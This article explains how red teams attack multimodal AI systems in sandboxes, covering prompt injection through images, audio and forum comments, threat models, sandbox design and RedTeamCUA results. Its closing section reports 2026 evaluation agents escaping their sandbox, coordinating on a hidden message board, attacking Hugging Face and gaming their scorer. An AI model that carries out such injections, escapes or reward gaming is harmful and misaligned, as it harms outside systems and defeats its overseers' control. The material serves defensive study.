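# Red teaming of multimodal AI systems before release: simulated multi-step attacks in isolated environments

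## What a multimodal system is and what red teaming it means

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, still images, sound or video. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about an uploaded photograph and a program that operates a computer's mouse based on what is on the screen. Red teaming such a system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The attackers, called the red team, may be people or software that people direct. The model or application they attack is called the target. Before release, they work on a copy of the system that has no connection to real users, so that an attack can succeed without hurting anyone.

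### How a picture or a sound reaches the model

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The network transforms these lists through many layers, then gives a probability for every possible next token.

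A picture contains no tokens to look up, so the model needs another way to turn it into vectors. According to *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026), current models typically add two parts for this, a vision encoder and a projector. The vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture into a set of numerical vectors. The projector converts these vectors into the format of text embeddings, producing what are called visual tokens. If the picture yields *m* visual tokens and the user's question has *n* text tokens, the first layer of the language model receives a single sequence of *m* + *n* vectors of equal length. Each later layer applies the same weights to visual tokens as to text tokens.

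*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) presents an openly published model of this type. Its encoder computes features for small patches of the picture. The projector joins the features of every four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network, so a picture of 1,024 patches would become 256 visual tokens. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that sound likewise passes through its own encoder and projector. Some earlier systems compressed their inputs far more. PandaGPT, a research chatbot from 2023, used an encoder that reduced a whole picture or recording to one vector, no bigger than the embedding of a single text token.

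Saying that the projector translates the picture into words overstates what it does. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, considered making an image whose representation would match that of a chosen sentence. They gave up the idea because the image encoder and the text embeddings came from different models, and no image's representation came close enough. Wang and colleagues found another reason for caution when they replaced the visual tokens in 13 models with random noise. Accuracy on a test of questions about pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, yet scores on four standard measures of similarity between visual and text representations barely differed between the noise and the real picture. They attribute much of that similarity to the shared weights, which push visual and text representations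 in the same directions regardless of their content.

In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, so the answer depends on the picture as well as the question. An instruction can therefore arrive through any modality. An ordinary program keeps its own commands separate from the file it opens, whereas generative models, according to NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, "combine the data and instruction channels". The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's document all enter one sequence, and the model cannot reliably identify which of them has authority.

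A simple way for an attacker to exploit this is to write the instruction on the picture, or speak it in the recording, and rely on the model to read or hear it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on PandaGPT and on LLaVA, another open research model, and it failed. They then used full access to the models' weights to compute changes to the pixels or the sound wave that made the model produce text of their choosing, while it still answered questions about the picture or recording correctly. Models have become much better at reading text in pictures since 2023, so this simple method has probably become easier.

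Evidence reported by NIST suggests that extra modalities don't protect a model from attack, even though it could check a picture against its caption. Changing one modality can mislead a multimodal model even when the others are intact, and researchers have built efficient attacks on several modalities at once.

### The application around the model

People usually use a model through an application, most of which is ordinary software. Suppose a user uploads a PDF and asks for a summary. A parser opens the file and extracts text and images, and a filter may check them for forbidden content. The application then adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and anything it has stored from earlier conversation before the model runs. A second filter may inspect the answer. If the application has tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, software carries out the calls the model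 requests, within the permissions the user or the developer has granted.

All of these parts can fail. In Owen-Jackson's IBM article *Stress-testing multimodal AI applications is a new frontier for red teams*, the company's security specialist Ruben Boonen points out that the libraries that parse images and extract text have had flaws. Filters are often language models too, and NIST warns that they are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Memory can prolong an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a chatbot include the attacker's instruction in its first answer. The application fed the whole conversation back in with each new question, so the instruction also shaped later answers.

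The damage from a successful attack depends largely on the system's permissions. A chatbot without tools can do harm by misleading its user, but one with access to a mailbox can also send the user's emails to a stranger.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that a red team should attack the whole system, since a real attacker looks for the weakest part, whether that is a model or ordinary code. They add that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and that a system can be secure despite insecure parts if the right controls surround them. This last point matters because nobody knows how to make a model that never follows a hostile instruction.

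A multimodal model can do more harm when it can act. NIST defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses its output to choose and run an action, and returns the result to the model for the next round. A computer-use agent is one that receives the contents of a screen and operates a mouse, keyboard, browser or terminal. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical task in which a user asks the agent to install an unfamiliar program and the agent looks for directions on a web forum. Anyone can comment on the forum, so an attacker can post a comment that mixes harmful commands with genuine installation steps, and the agent may run both on the user's own machine. If the agent works from screenshots, the comment reaches it as part of an image, so text in an image can lead it to change files on a real computer.

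### The vocabulary of attack

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and gives the model an input that gets it to produce what it was trained to refuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a report on the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, includes a jailbreak that used text laid over an image.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the system processes on the user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. NIST gives the example of an assistant in an email program that opens a hostile message and follows its instructions to forward other mail to the attacker. A developer can defend against a jailbreak by watching or banning the user, but the victim of an injection has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

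A *cross-modal attack* enters through one modality and takes effect in another, or spreads its parts over several. Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended an instruction into an audio clip, and PandaGPT answered a harmless question about the sound with a written phishing message. Owen-Jackson gives a hypothetical example of the second kind, in which false news stories and subtly altered price charts together mislead a bank's trading system.

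A *multi-step attack* causes harm through a sequence of actions, each of which may look innocent. In one group of Liao and colleagues' tests, the agent comes across a planted message online, opens a file on the user's computer and uploads it to a shared folder. Opening and uploading files are both routine, so the theft is apparent only from the whole sequence.

These categories overlap. A single attack can be an indirect injection, cross modalities and need five steps, and the most instructive exercises tend to combine categories in this way.

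A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that keeps the effects of a test away from real people and systems. Liao and colleagues use a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. If an agent deletes a file there, nothing of value is lost, and the testers can restore the machine to its earlier state and try again.

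### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called tiger teams. After the attacks of September 2001, such exercises expanded to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff, because a real intruder would use whatever worked.

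Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. The team first dealt with ordinary security flaws and with classical machine-learning models, which sort or score data rather than write text. Generative models changed the work because a system that converses and draws can do harm through what it produces, even when its code is correct. Public interest followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

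AI red teaming developed somewhat separately from the older practice of red teaming networks. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review of both fields to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on network red teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the network papers did. But no AI paper reported the preparatory stages that network teams treat as routine, such as agreeing on terms beforehand and scanning the system for weak points. Papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but reporting habits alone probably don't explain a gap this complete.

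Red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone committed to it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced it to a search for faults in a finished model. Their criticism applies to any exercise held shortly before release. A team that receives a nearly complete product can still find serious faults and argue for delay, but by then it is hard to reconsider whether the product needs access to the user's mailbox at all.

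### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method. For example, HarmBench and JailbreakBench measure how easily models can be jailbroken, and AgentDojo measures whether hostile data returned by a tool can hijack an agent. Because everyone runs the same cases, results can be compared across models, and developers can easily repeat the test after every change.

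A benchmark's fixed cases also limit what it can find, because they cover the harms its makers thought of, in settings that may have little in common with the product. A red team starts from the product, asks who would want to abuse it, and changes its approach when an attempt fails. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes the aim as going beyond model safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems. Adapting in this way matters because, according to NIST, new defences often look very strong at first and then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

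Red team results are hard to compare and easy to overinterpret. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. An exercise that finds no weakness proves even less because, as NIST cautions, evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

In practice, red teaming and benchmarking support each other. Liao and colleagues built a red-teaming environment in which testers can construct new attacks, then used it to create a benchmark of 864 fixed cases. The cases pair 9 ordinary tasks with 24 hostile goals, with 4 variants of each pairing. An attack that a red team discovers can later become a standard test case, though it will no longer be a surprise.

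Conventional security testing consists of analyzing code for errors, scanning for known vulnerabilities, feeding programs malformed input until something breaks (fuzzing), and trying to break into software and networks as an intruder would (penetration testing).

Owen-Jackson asserts that simulated attacks on multimodal systems reveal weaknesses that traditional security will almost certainly miss, but an imagined trading fraud is not enough to support this claim. The value of such an exercise depends on how the team runs it, what it finds, and what the developer does with the findings.

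## Choosing the attacker, the goal and the rules

A red team bases the design of its exercise on a threat model, a written statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Teams have often left this statement vague. Carnegie Mellon University (2024), advising NIST on the red teaming of generative AI, noted that some earlier exercises had targets as broad as "risks to national security". Organizers apparently choose broad targets so that testers will explore every kind of risk, but this can lead testers to focus on the risks that are easiest to explore.

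### The parts of Microsoft's scheme

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* sets out the terms Microsoft's AI Red Team uses to describe all its exercises. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the team imitates. *Tactics* are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance. *Techniques* are the methods used to complete a stage, such as a jailbreak, and a *procedure* is the steps another tester would need to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. Where it can, the team matches its tactics and techniques to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

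Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. The actor is a scammer, who sends a message with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is the model's difficulty telling its developer's instructions from the text of an email. The impact depends on what happens when the user clicks the link, which could steal data or install malware.

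Distinguishing a weakness from its impact helps with fixes, because an attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need more than one fix. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams devise the fixes.

The actor can also be someone with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice and receives a harmful answer. Microsoft's team considers this probably worse than giving the same answer to someone who worked to extract it, yet most AI safety research assumes a hostile user. Testers from network security, where the job is to imitate intruders, could easily overlook the innocent user.

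### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's team advises starting with impact, although it comes last in the scheme, and working backwards to the paths that lead to it. A team that starts with a favourite technique may well get it to work without finding anything that matters to the product's users. The guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly tells teams to develop risk scenarios before attack scenarios.

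In the email assistant example, the harm could be that a stranger obtains the user's private messages. The assistant would have to send the messages out or show the user a link that transmits them. Before that, it must have read something the stranger wrote, perhaps an email, an attached document or a picture in either. This gives the team a short list of paths to try. The team can also suggest early on that the developer close most of these paths by building an assistant that can neither send mail nor display outside links.

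When deciding which harms to consider, it helps to ask what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is far more dangerous when summarizing patients' records than when helping with short stories. Some attacks work only on systems with certain abilities. A large model may obey an instruction written in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits, while a small model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it with base64 would waste effort. Similarly, text in an image threatens only a model that can read it, so an upgrade that improves reading may make possible an attack that could not have worked when the team last tested.

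When several paths lead to the same harm, Microsoft's team tries the simple ones first. Attacks that use tiny, computed changes to an input, like those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on PandaGPT, take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. In the team's experience, crude methods often work as well or better, and real attackers prefer them. This preference is also a reason to record how much effort each attack took, since the practical aim of a defence is to make an attack cost more than it earns.

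### Limiting the attacker's powers

NIST's classification of attacks, as the OECD summarizes it, covers the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Microsoft's scheme has no separate entry for access or knowledge, which largely determine whether a result applies outside the laboratory.

In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, the attacker can write or influence the documents the agent retrieves and the output of its tools, but cannot edit the system prompt, the defences or the code that scores the test. The attacker wins if the model reveals a planted secret string, produces a particular marker or chooses a forbidden action. Without the ban on editing the scoring code, an attacker could appear to succeed by changing the score.

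For an agent that browses the web, the hardest decision is how much of a page the attacker controls. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) limits the attacker to people such as commenters, reviewers, third-party sellers and advertisers, and trusts whoever runs the site. The forum commenter in RedTeamCUA has similar powers. *WebInject* (2025) gives the attacker the source code of the whole page and the internal parameters of the agent's model, but does not let the attacker alter the agent's screenshots directly, because the user may be running the agent on a private machine.

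Giving the simulated attacker too much access can badly mislead a developer. Suppose the product is a shopping agent for a large retailer, and the test lets the attacker rewrite the retailer's pages. From a high success rate, the developer would learn little about the danger from hostile reviews, which the agent will actually face, and might spend months on defences against pixel changes that no reviewer could make. An intruder with that much control over the shop could also steal from its human customers, so the agent would probably not be the retailer's main concern.

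For other products, testers can fairly assume that the attacker controls a whole page, because anyone can set up a website and an agent that browses the open web will sometimes land on a hostile one. *WAInjectBench* (2025) therefore treats a site's owner and a malicious user of the site as different attackers. The owner can add pop-ups or change any pixel on the page, while the user can only post comments or upload images. Testers should keep results for the two separate, because an average would not show how well the system resists either one.

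Some researchers build the limit on the attacker into the test. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a model that simulates web pages sits between the attacker and the agent. If the attacker requests a notice that an author could have placed on the page, the simulator adds it in the page's style. It tones down or drops implausible requests, such as one to remove the site. This means a person doesn't have to check every attack, but the test depends on how well the simulator distinguishes plausible requests from implausible ones.

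A test can also be too easy for the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found this fault in WASP, an existing benchmark. WASP hid the attacker's instructions in the description of a reported software problem, then asked the agent to post a standard reply. The agent could do this without reading the description, so it might have passed only because it skipped the dangerous text. The problem's title, "A note from a gentleman thief", was also conspicuous. The revised test gives the report an ordinary title and makes the reply depend on what the description contains.

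### The eight phases of an exercise

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for comment, so details may have changed.

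| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Sets objectives, brings together the necessary skills and agrees on rules of engagement |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target, for example guessing the model's family from the way it refuses unsafe requests |
| 3. Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system, with its data flows and safeguards |
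| 4. Exploitation | Carries out the attacks, including any hidden in images or audio |
| 5. Persistence | Checks whether an attack outlasts one chat session, and whether it can lead the system into restricted actions |
| 6. Impact assessment | Works out what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is |
| 7. Reporting | Scores the results reproducibly and explains them to executives, engineers and compliance staff |
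| 8. Remediation | Turns successful attacks into tests that developers can rerun after each change, and into rules for monitoring |

Three phases precede the first attack and supply the preparation that Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red teaming. Mapping needs particular care in a multimodal system because a single uploaded file can expose both the parser and the model to attack.

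### The team and its rules of engagement

The red team needs both security testers, who know how to attack parsers, networks and permissions, and machine-learning specialists, who understand encoders and training. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a vendor's guide to OWASP's earlier advice, adds specialists in ethics or compliance.

Subject experts join a red team mainly to judge results. Microsoft's team finds that a language model can reliably recognize simple failures such as hate speech, but is less reliable in fields like medicine, where only an expert can say whether an answer is dangerous. A tester without medical training might approve a fluent answer that recommends a harmful dose.

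Speakers of languages other than English can test whether safeguards hold in those languages and whether a phrase that is harmless in one culture is offensive in another. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team speak 17 languages, according to *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025). Evidence is mixed on whether safeguards fail in other languages. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals transferred surprisingly well, although the safety training had been only in English. It is still unclear whether this holds for languages with less training data.

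Even a large company may lack some of the expertise that red teaming requires. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft announces gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of outside specialists who can join exercises directly. The company argues that no internal team can reproduce all the regional and technical knowledge of these outsiders. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no count of the weaknesses outsiders found that employees had missed.

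The rules of engagement specify what the testers may touch, how long they have and whom they must call if something goes wrong. Japan AISI calls for the organization to settle the budget, any outside contractors, the test environment and the route for escalating problems before attacks begin. A tester who finds real customer data then already knows whom to tell. The rules should also cover the testers' welfare. Microsoft's team warns that the work can expose people to a lot of disturbing material and that they need to be able to step away from it.

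### A worked example: the trading application

The false news stories and altered price charts mentioned earlier come from a scenario that IBM invented to illustrate a cross-modal attack. In Owen-Jackson's account, an investment bank uses an application that analyzes news and analysts' reports to gauge market sentiment, and price charts to predict where a share is heading. A dishonest hedge fund manager floods online news sources with invented stories and makes invisible changes to the charts. The application recommends buying at inflated prices, the bank follows its advice, and the manager sells shares he already owns.

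False stories that the application reads while making a decision are manipulated input, although Owen-Jackson's article calls them "data poisoning". Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. According to the law firm Baker Botts, NIST also separates poisoning during training from changes to the input of a deployed system, and Owen-Jackson's article makes the same distinction a few paragraphs later. The article also describes the application as learning continuously, so the stories could become poisoning if the bank later trained the model on them. A red team would have to test that case separately, by retraining a copy of the model on the false stories and checking its decisions. If the stories contain only false claims and no instructions, they aren't indirect prompt injections.

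A red team could define the system as the whole application, including any check between a recommendation and an order. The actor would be the manager, who owns shares in one company and has no inside access to the bank. His goal would be to get the bank to buy those shares.

The first entry point is the news feed. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a similar attack with a deliberately weak attacker, who knew nothing about the agent's model or instructions. The attacker could only post text on public channels such as social media and investor forums, and could not take over a major news agency. False information changed the decisions of a simple trading agent in 62% of runs across 15 American shares, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. Two false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over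 inflated revenue, changed the decision every time. Neither would suit the manager, who needs good news. A rumour of a friendly takeover would suit him better, and it changed the decision in 78% of runs.

The charts are harder to justify as an entry point. If the bank draws its own charts from an exchange's prices, an outsider cannot alter them without breaking into the bank or its supplier. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to market data could steer automated traders, but it assumed the attacker could manipulate the data stream. The manager can remain an outsider only if the application also reads charts that other people publish, for example in investors' posts. IBM's scenario doesn't include this detail, so the team would have to ask the developer. If the application reads only the bank's own charts, the team should drop this entry point or assign it to a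 stronger attacker who has compromised the supplier.

If the application reads published charts, the testers may add stories and chart images to the sandbox's copy of the public feeds. They may not touch the model, its instructions, its training data, the exchange's prices or the software that records the results. They also may not post anything on a real site or place a real order. In 2013, hijackers of the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

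To define success, the team first records what the application recommends from clean inputs. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the agent's action or the number of shares, after confirming that 150 runs without an attack produced no changes. That definition is too loose here, because the manager would lose money if the bank sold. An attack succeeds only if the application recommends buying his shares when it would otherwise have recommended holding or selling them, and the recommendation passes the bank's checks. The team should try the stories alone, the charts alone and then both together, because if the stories are enough, the team hasn't demonstrated a cross-modal weakness. The team cannot show that the manager would profit, since that depends on how real traders would respond.

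The team stops at once if a test item leaves the sandbox or an order reaches a real market, and reports the accident through the agreed channel. Otherwise it stops when it has reproduced a successful attack enough times for the developer to study it, or when it has used up its allotted time and attempts. If it stops because it has used up its time and attempts, the report should give the number of attempts and the attacker's powers.

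## Building the isolated environment and keeping it closed

The invented stories in the trading exercise must reach the application but not anyone who might trade on them. Testers therefore copy the parts of the world that the system will interact with and isolate the copy from the real ones. The results may not apply to the product if the copy is poor, and the test can harm people outside it if the isolation is incomplete, as several leading AI companies discovered in 2026.

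### The parts of a sandbox

For a computer-use agent, the main part of the environment is usually a virtual machine, where the agent can delete system files or install malicious software without harming the real computer underneath (the host). Liao and colleagues give their agents an Ubuntu Linux machine with a terminal, a file manager and a code editor.

A container is a lighter form of isolation. It holds one program and the files that program needs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. This makes containers suitable for copied websites, since one test may need several sites. But hostile code that exploits a flaw in the shared core may reach the host, so testers who expect an agent to run dangerous code have good reason to put a virtual machine around it.

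Testers run copies of websites on their own servers so that the attacker has somewhere to post and the agent has something to read. They often use open-source programs that resemble a commercial site, and fill them with realistic posts and files. An imitation email server accepts whatever the agent sends and stores it for the testers instead of delivering it. An imitation payment service can approve a purchase without moving any money. Many attacks end in a message or a payment, so without these services they would stop just before the harm, and the testers would have to guess what would have happened next.

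The passwords, customer records and private documents in a sandbox should all be fake. Liao and colleagues made up every file on their virtual machine. If each fake secret is a unique string, testers can detect a leak by searching the agent's outgoing messages for it. A sandbox usually also needs one real secret, the key its software uses to reach the model on the developer's servers. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises external testers to keep this key outside the environment so that the agent cannot read it.

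Testers reset the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its entire state, so that every attempt starts from the same point and a second tester can repeat it. But the snapshot may cover only part of the environment. If several machines share a service, anything an agent writes to that service can remain after the reset and affect the next test.

Blocking outgoing traffic keeps the agent from reaching real sites. The safest rule is to refuse every connection except the few that the test requires, but each exception gives the agent something to attack. For example, agents that write programs often need to install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. OpenAI supplied these through a service inside its own network so that the test containers did not need to contact public sites, but in July 2026 this service became the route out of the isolated environment.

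Logs record what the agent saw, wrote and did, and which addresses its machine tried to contact. Testers need them to reconstruct a successful attack and to notice an escape while it is happening. Testers should collect the logs outside the machine the agent controls, because an agent that can run commands may also be able to edit the record of them.

Several of these parts may also belong to the finished product. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes restricted secrets, sandboxes for running code and audit logs in its basic design for an agent. A red team should reproduce such controls in the test as the product will have them, and keep its own barriers separate. Otherwise, it may credit the application with protection that only the laboratory provides.

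### Safety against realism

The cheapest environment has simulated tools and no screen. When the agent calls a mailbox or a calendar, software returns a prepared or invented answer as text. AgentDojo and two other agent tests, ToolEmu and InjecAgent, work this way. Since the tools don't act on anything real, a successful attack can't hurt anyone, and testers can run thousands of cases. But the agent never has to find a page, read a comment in a screenshot or click the right button. This is a serious omission for a multimodal system, because the test never uses the vision encoder.

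Copied websites give the agent a screen to work with again, and it can post, buy or delete things on working pages. WASP, whose faults the previous section described, runs on copied websites, as do the adversarial benchmarks VWA-Adv, DoomArena and SafeArena. The harm in these tests stays inside the browser because they don't include a user's computer with files to steal. They therefore can't simulate an attack that starts on a web page and ends in the user's documents.

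OSWorld, a widely used environment for measuring how well agents operate a computer, provides a full desktop with those files in a virtual machine, but its browser can visit the live web. OS-Harm, a safety benchmark built on OSWorld, keeps this web access, so an agent that an attacker hijacks during the test could upload a file to a real site. Some researchers have attacked agents on live services, which gives the most realistic results but exposes real users to harm.

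None of these designs is best for every purpose. After each change to a model, simulated tools are enough to check whether it still obeys instructions in a tool's output. They aren't enough to test whether a desktop agent will hand over a user's files, because that depends on many steps on a realistic screen. The obvious way to test this is to keep the full desktop and replace the live web with copies.

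### RedTeamCUA: a desktop joined to copied websites

Liao and colleagues built this combination by pointing the browser on OSWorld's desktop at three websites running in containers on their own servers: ownCloud, a file-sharing service like Google Drive; a forum like Reddit; and RocketChat, a workplace chat service like Slack. The attacker's text can appear in a shared document on ownCloud, a public comment on the forum or a direct message on RocketChat. A script writes the text straight into the site's database, so the same attack is in place every time the test begins.

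The benchmark's nine user tasks consist of three software installations, three changes to system settings and three projects to download and set up. Each task requires the agent to look up instructions online and follow them on the user's machine, which is the behavior an attacker would want to exploit.

The 24 attacker goals cover the classic concerns of computer security. Attacks on confidentiality make the agent send the user's files out through the chat, the file store or the forum. Attacks on integrity alter or delete data, and attacks on availability stop a service or fill the disk. Each pairing of a task with a goal has four variants, because the user's request is either vague or specific and the attacker's instruction is in either ordinary language or code. With 9 tasks, this makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 cases.

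The planted text is written to seem important and to make the harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task. The attacker can't see the user's request, but every test case assumes the attacker has guessed it correctly. The results therefore apply to attacks that fit the agent's task well, and the success rate across everything an agent reads in a working day would be far lower.

All the injections were text on pages, with no doctored images, hidden pixel changes or misleading pop-ups. The benchmark is still relevant to multimodal systems because the agents read the injected text from screenshots. When Liao and colleagues instead gave agents the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for screen-reading software, attacks succeeded less often, but the agents could become worse at the user's tasks.

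#### Starting at the injection

In early trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o often failed to find the page containing the attack. Counting such failures as resistance would make an agent look safer merely because it navigated poorly. For the main results, Liao and colleagues therefore used recorded actions to bring each agent to the right page and let it continue from there. They ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Scripts checked whether the harm had occurred on the machine, and GPT-4o judged from the record whether the agent had attempted it.

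| Agent | Attack success rate | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 14.1% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, asks the user to confirm important actions and raises an alarm when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if it set off the alarm or if Operator asked for confirmation during the harmful action. The 7.6% attack success rate therefore depends on the user paying attention and saying no. When the simulated user allowed everything, the rate was four times as high. A developer whose customers will leave the agent working overnight should plan around the higher rate.

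The gap between attempts and successes is widest for theft. None of the seven agent configurations stole a file through the forum or the file store, yet GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-store cases. Collecting a file and posting it elsewhere takes several correct steps, and these agents usually got one wrong. Over the chat service, where sending a file is easier, GPT-4o tried every time and succeeded in 30% of cases. It failed on the other two sites because it made mistakes that a better model would not make.

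Attacks through the chat service worked best overall. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a stranger's comment, and that sending data looks more natural in a chat. Their results don't separate the two explanations, because the sites differ in both respects.

They tried additional defences on the 50 cases with the highest attack success rates. The better of two detection systems found only 30% of the injections. With a warning in the system prompt, attacks still succeeded about 50% of the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unchecked Operator. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to rank a user's instructions above the data it reads, followed the attacker's instructions in about half the tasks.

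#### Running the task from beginning to end

Liao and colleagues used the same 50 cases for their end-to-end tests, in which the agent starts with the user's request and has to navigate to the page on its own. They added newer Claude models and inspected the outcomes by hand.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Failed to reach the page | Recognized the injection in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 | 0 |
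| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |

The 83% for Opus 4.5 is not comparable with the 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the main results, because the 42.9% covers all 864 cases, while the end-to-end tests used only cases already known to work well. On those 50 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for the attack every time when it started at the injection and half the time when it had to navigate to it.

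Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same end-to-end rate for different reasons. The older model got lost in 15 cases and failed to complete the attacker's instructions in another 7. Opus 4.6 reached the page in every case, identified half the attacks and carried out the other half. Opus 4.5, which came between them, could finish almost anything and rarely identified an attack. Operator's alarm stopped 30 of the 50 attacks and its requests for permission stopped another 3, so its low rate again depends on the user.

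With 50 cases, each outcome moves the rate by two percentage points, and the cases overlap in their tasks and goals. The fall from 83% to 50% is still large enough to suggest that Opus 4.6 had improved. We can probably infer little from it about doctored screenshots, which neither model faced.

### How test environments failed in 2026

In RedTeamCUA, an agent has an ordinary computing task, and the danger comes from instructions in a stranger's comment. The environments that failed in 2026 held agents that had been told to break into computers. AI companies run such tests to learn how much a model could help a criminal, and they switch off some of its safeguards so that refusals do not hide its abilities. These tests measure cyber capability, so they do not show how often an injected instruction would succeed. The failures are relevant here because injection tests use the same virtual machines,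 containers and network rules.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents escaped their sandbox through previously unknown flaws in the internal package service, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

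The agents used login credentials left exposed online and further unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

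OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the package service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this unauthorized message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

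Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

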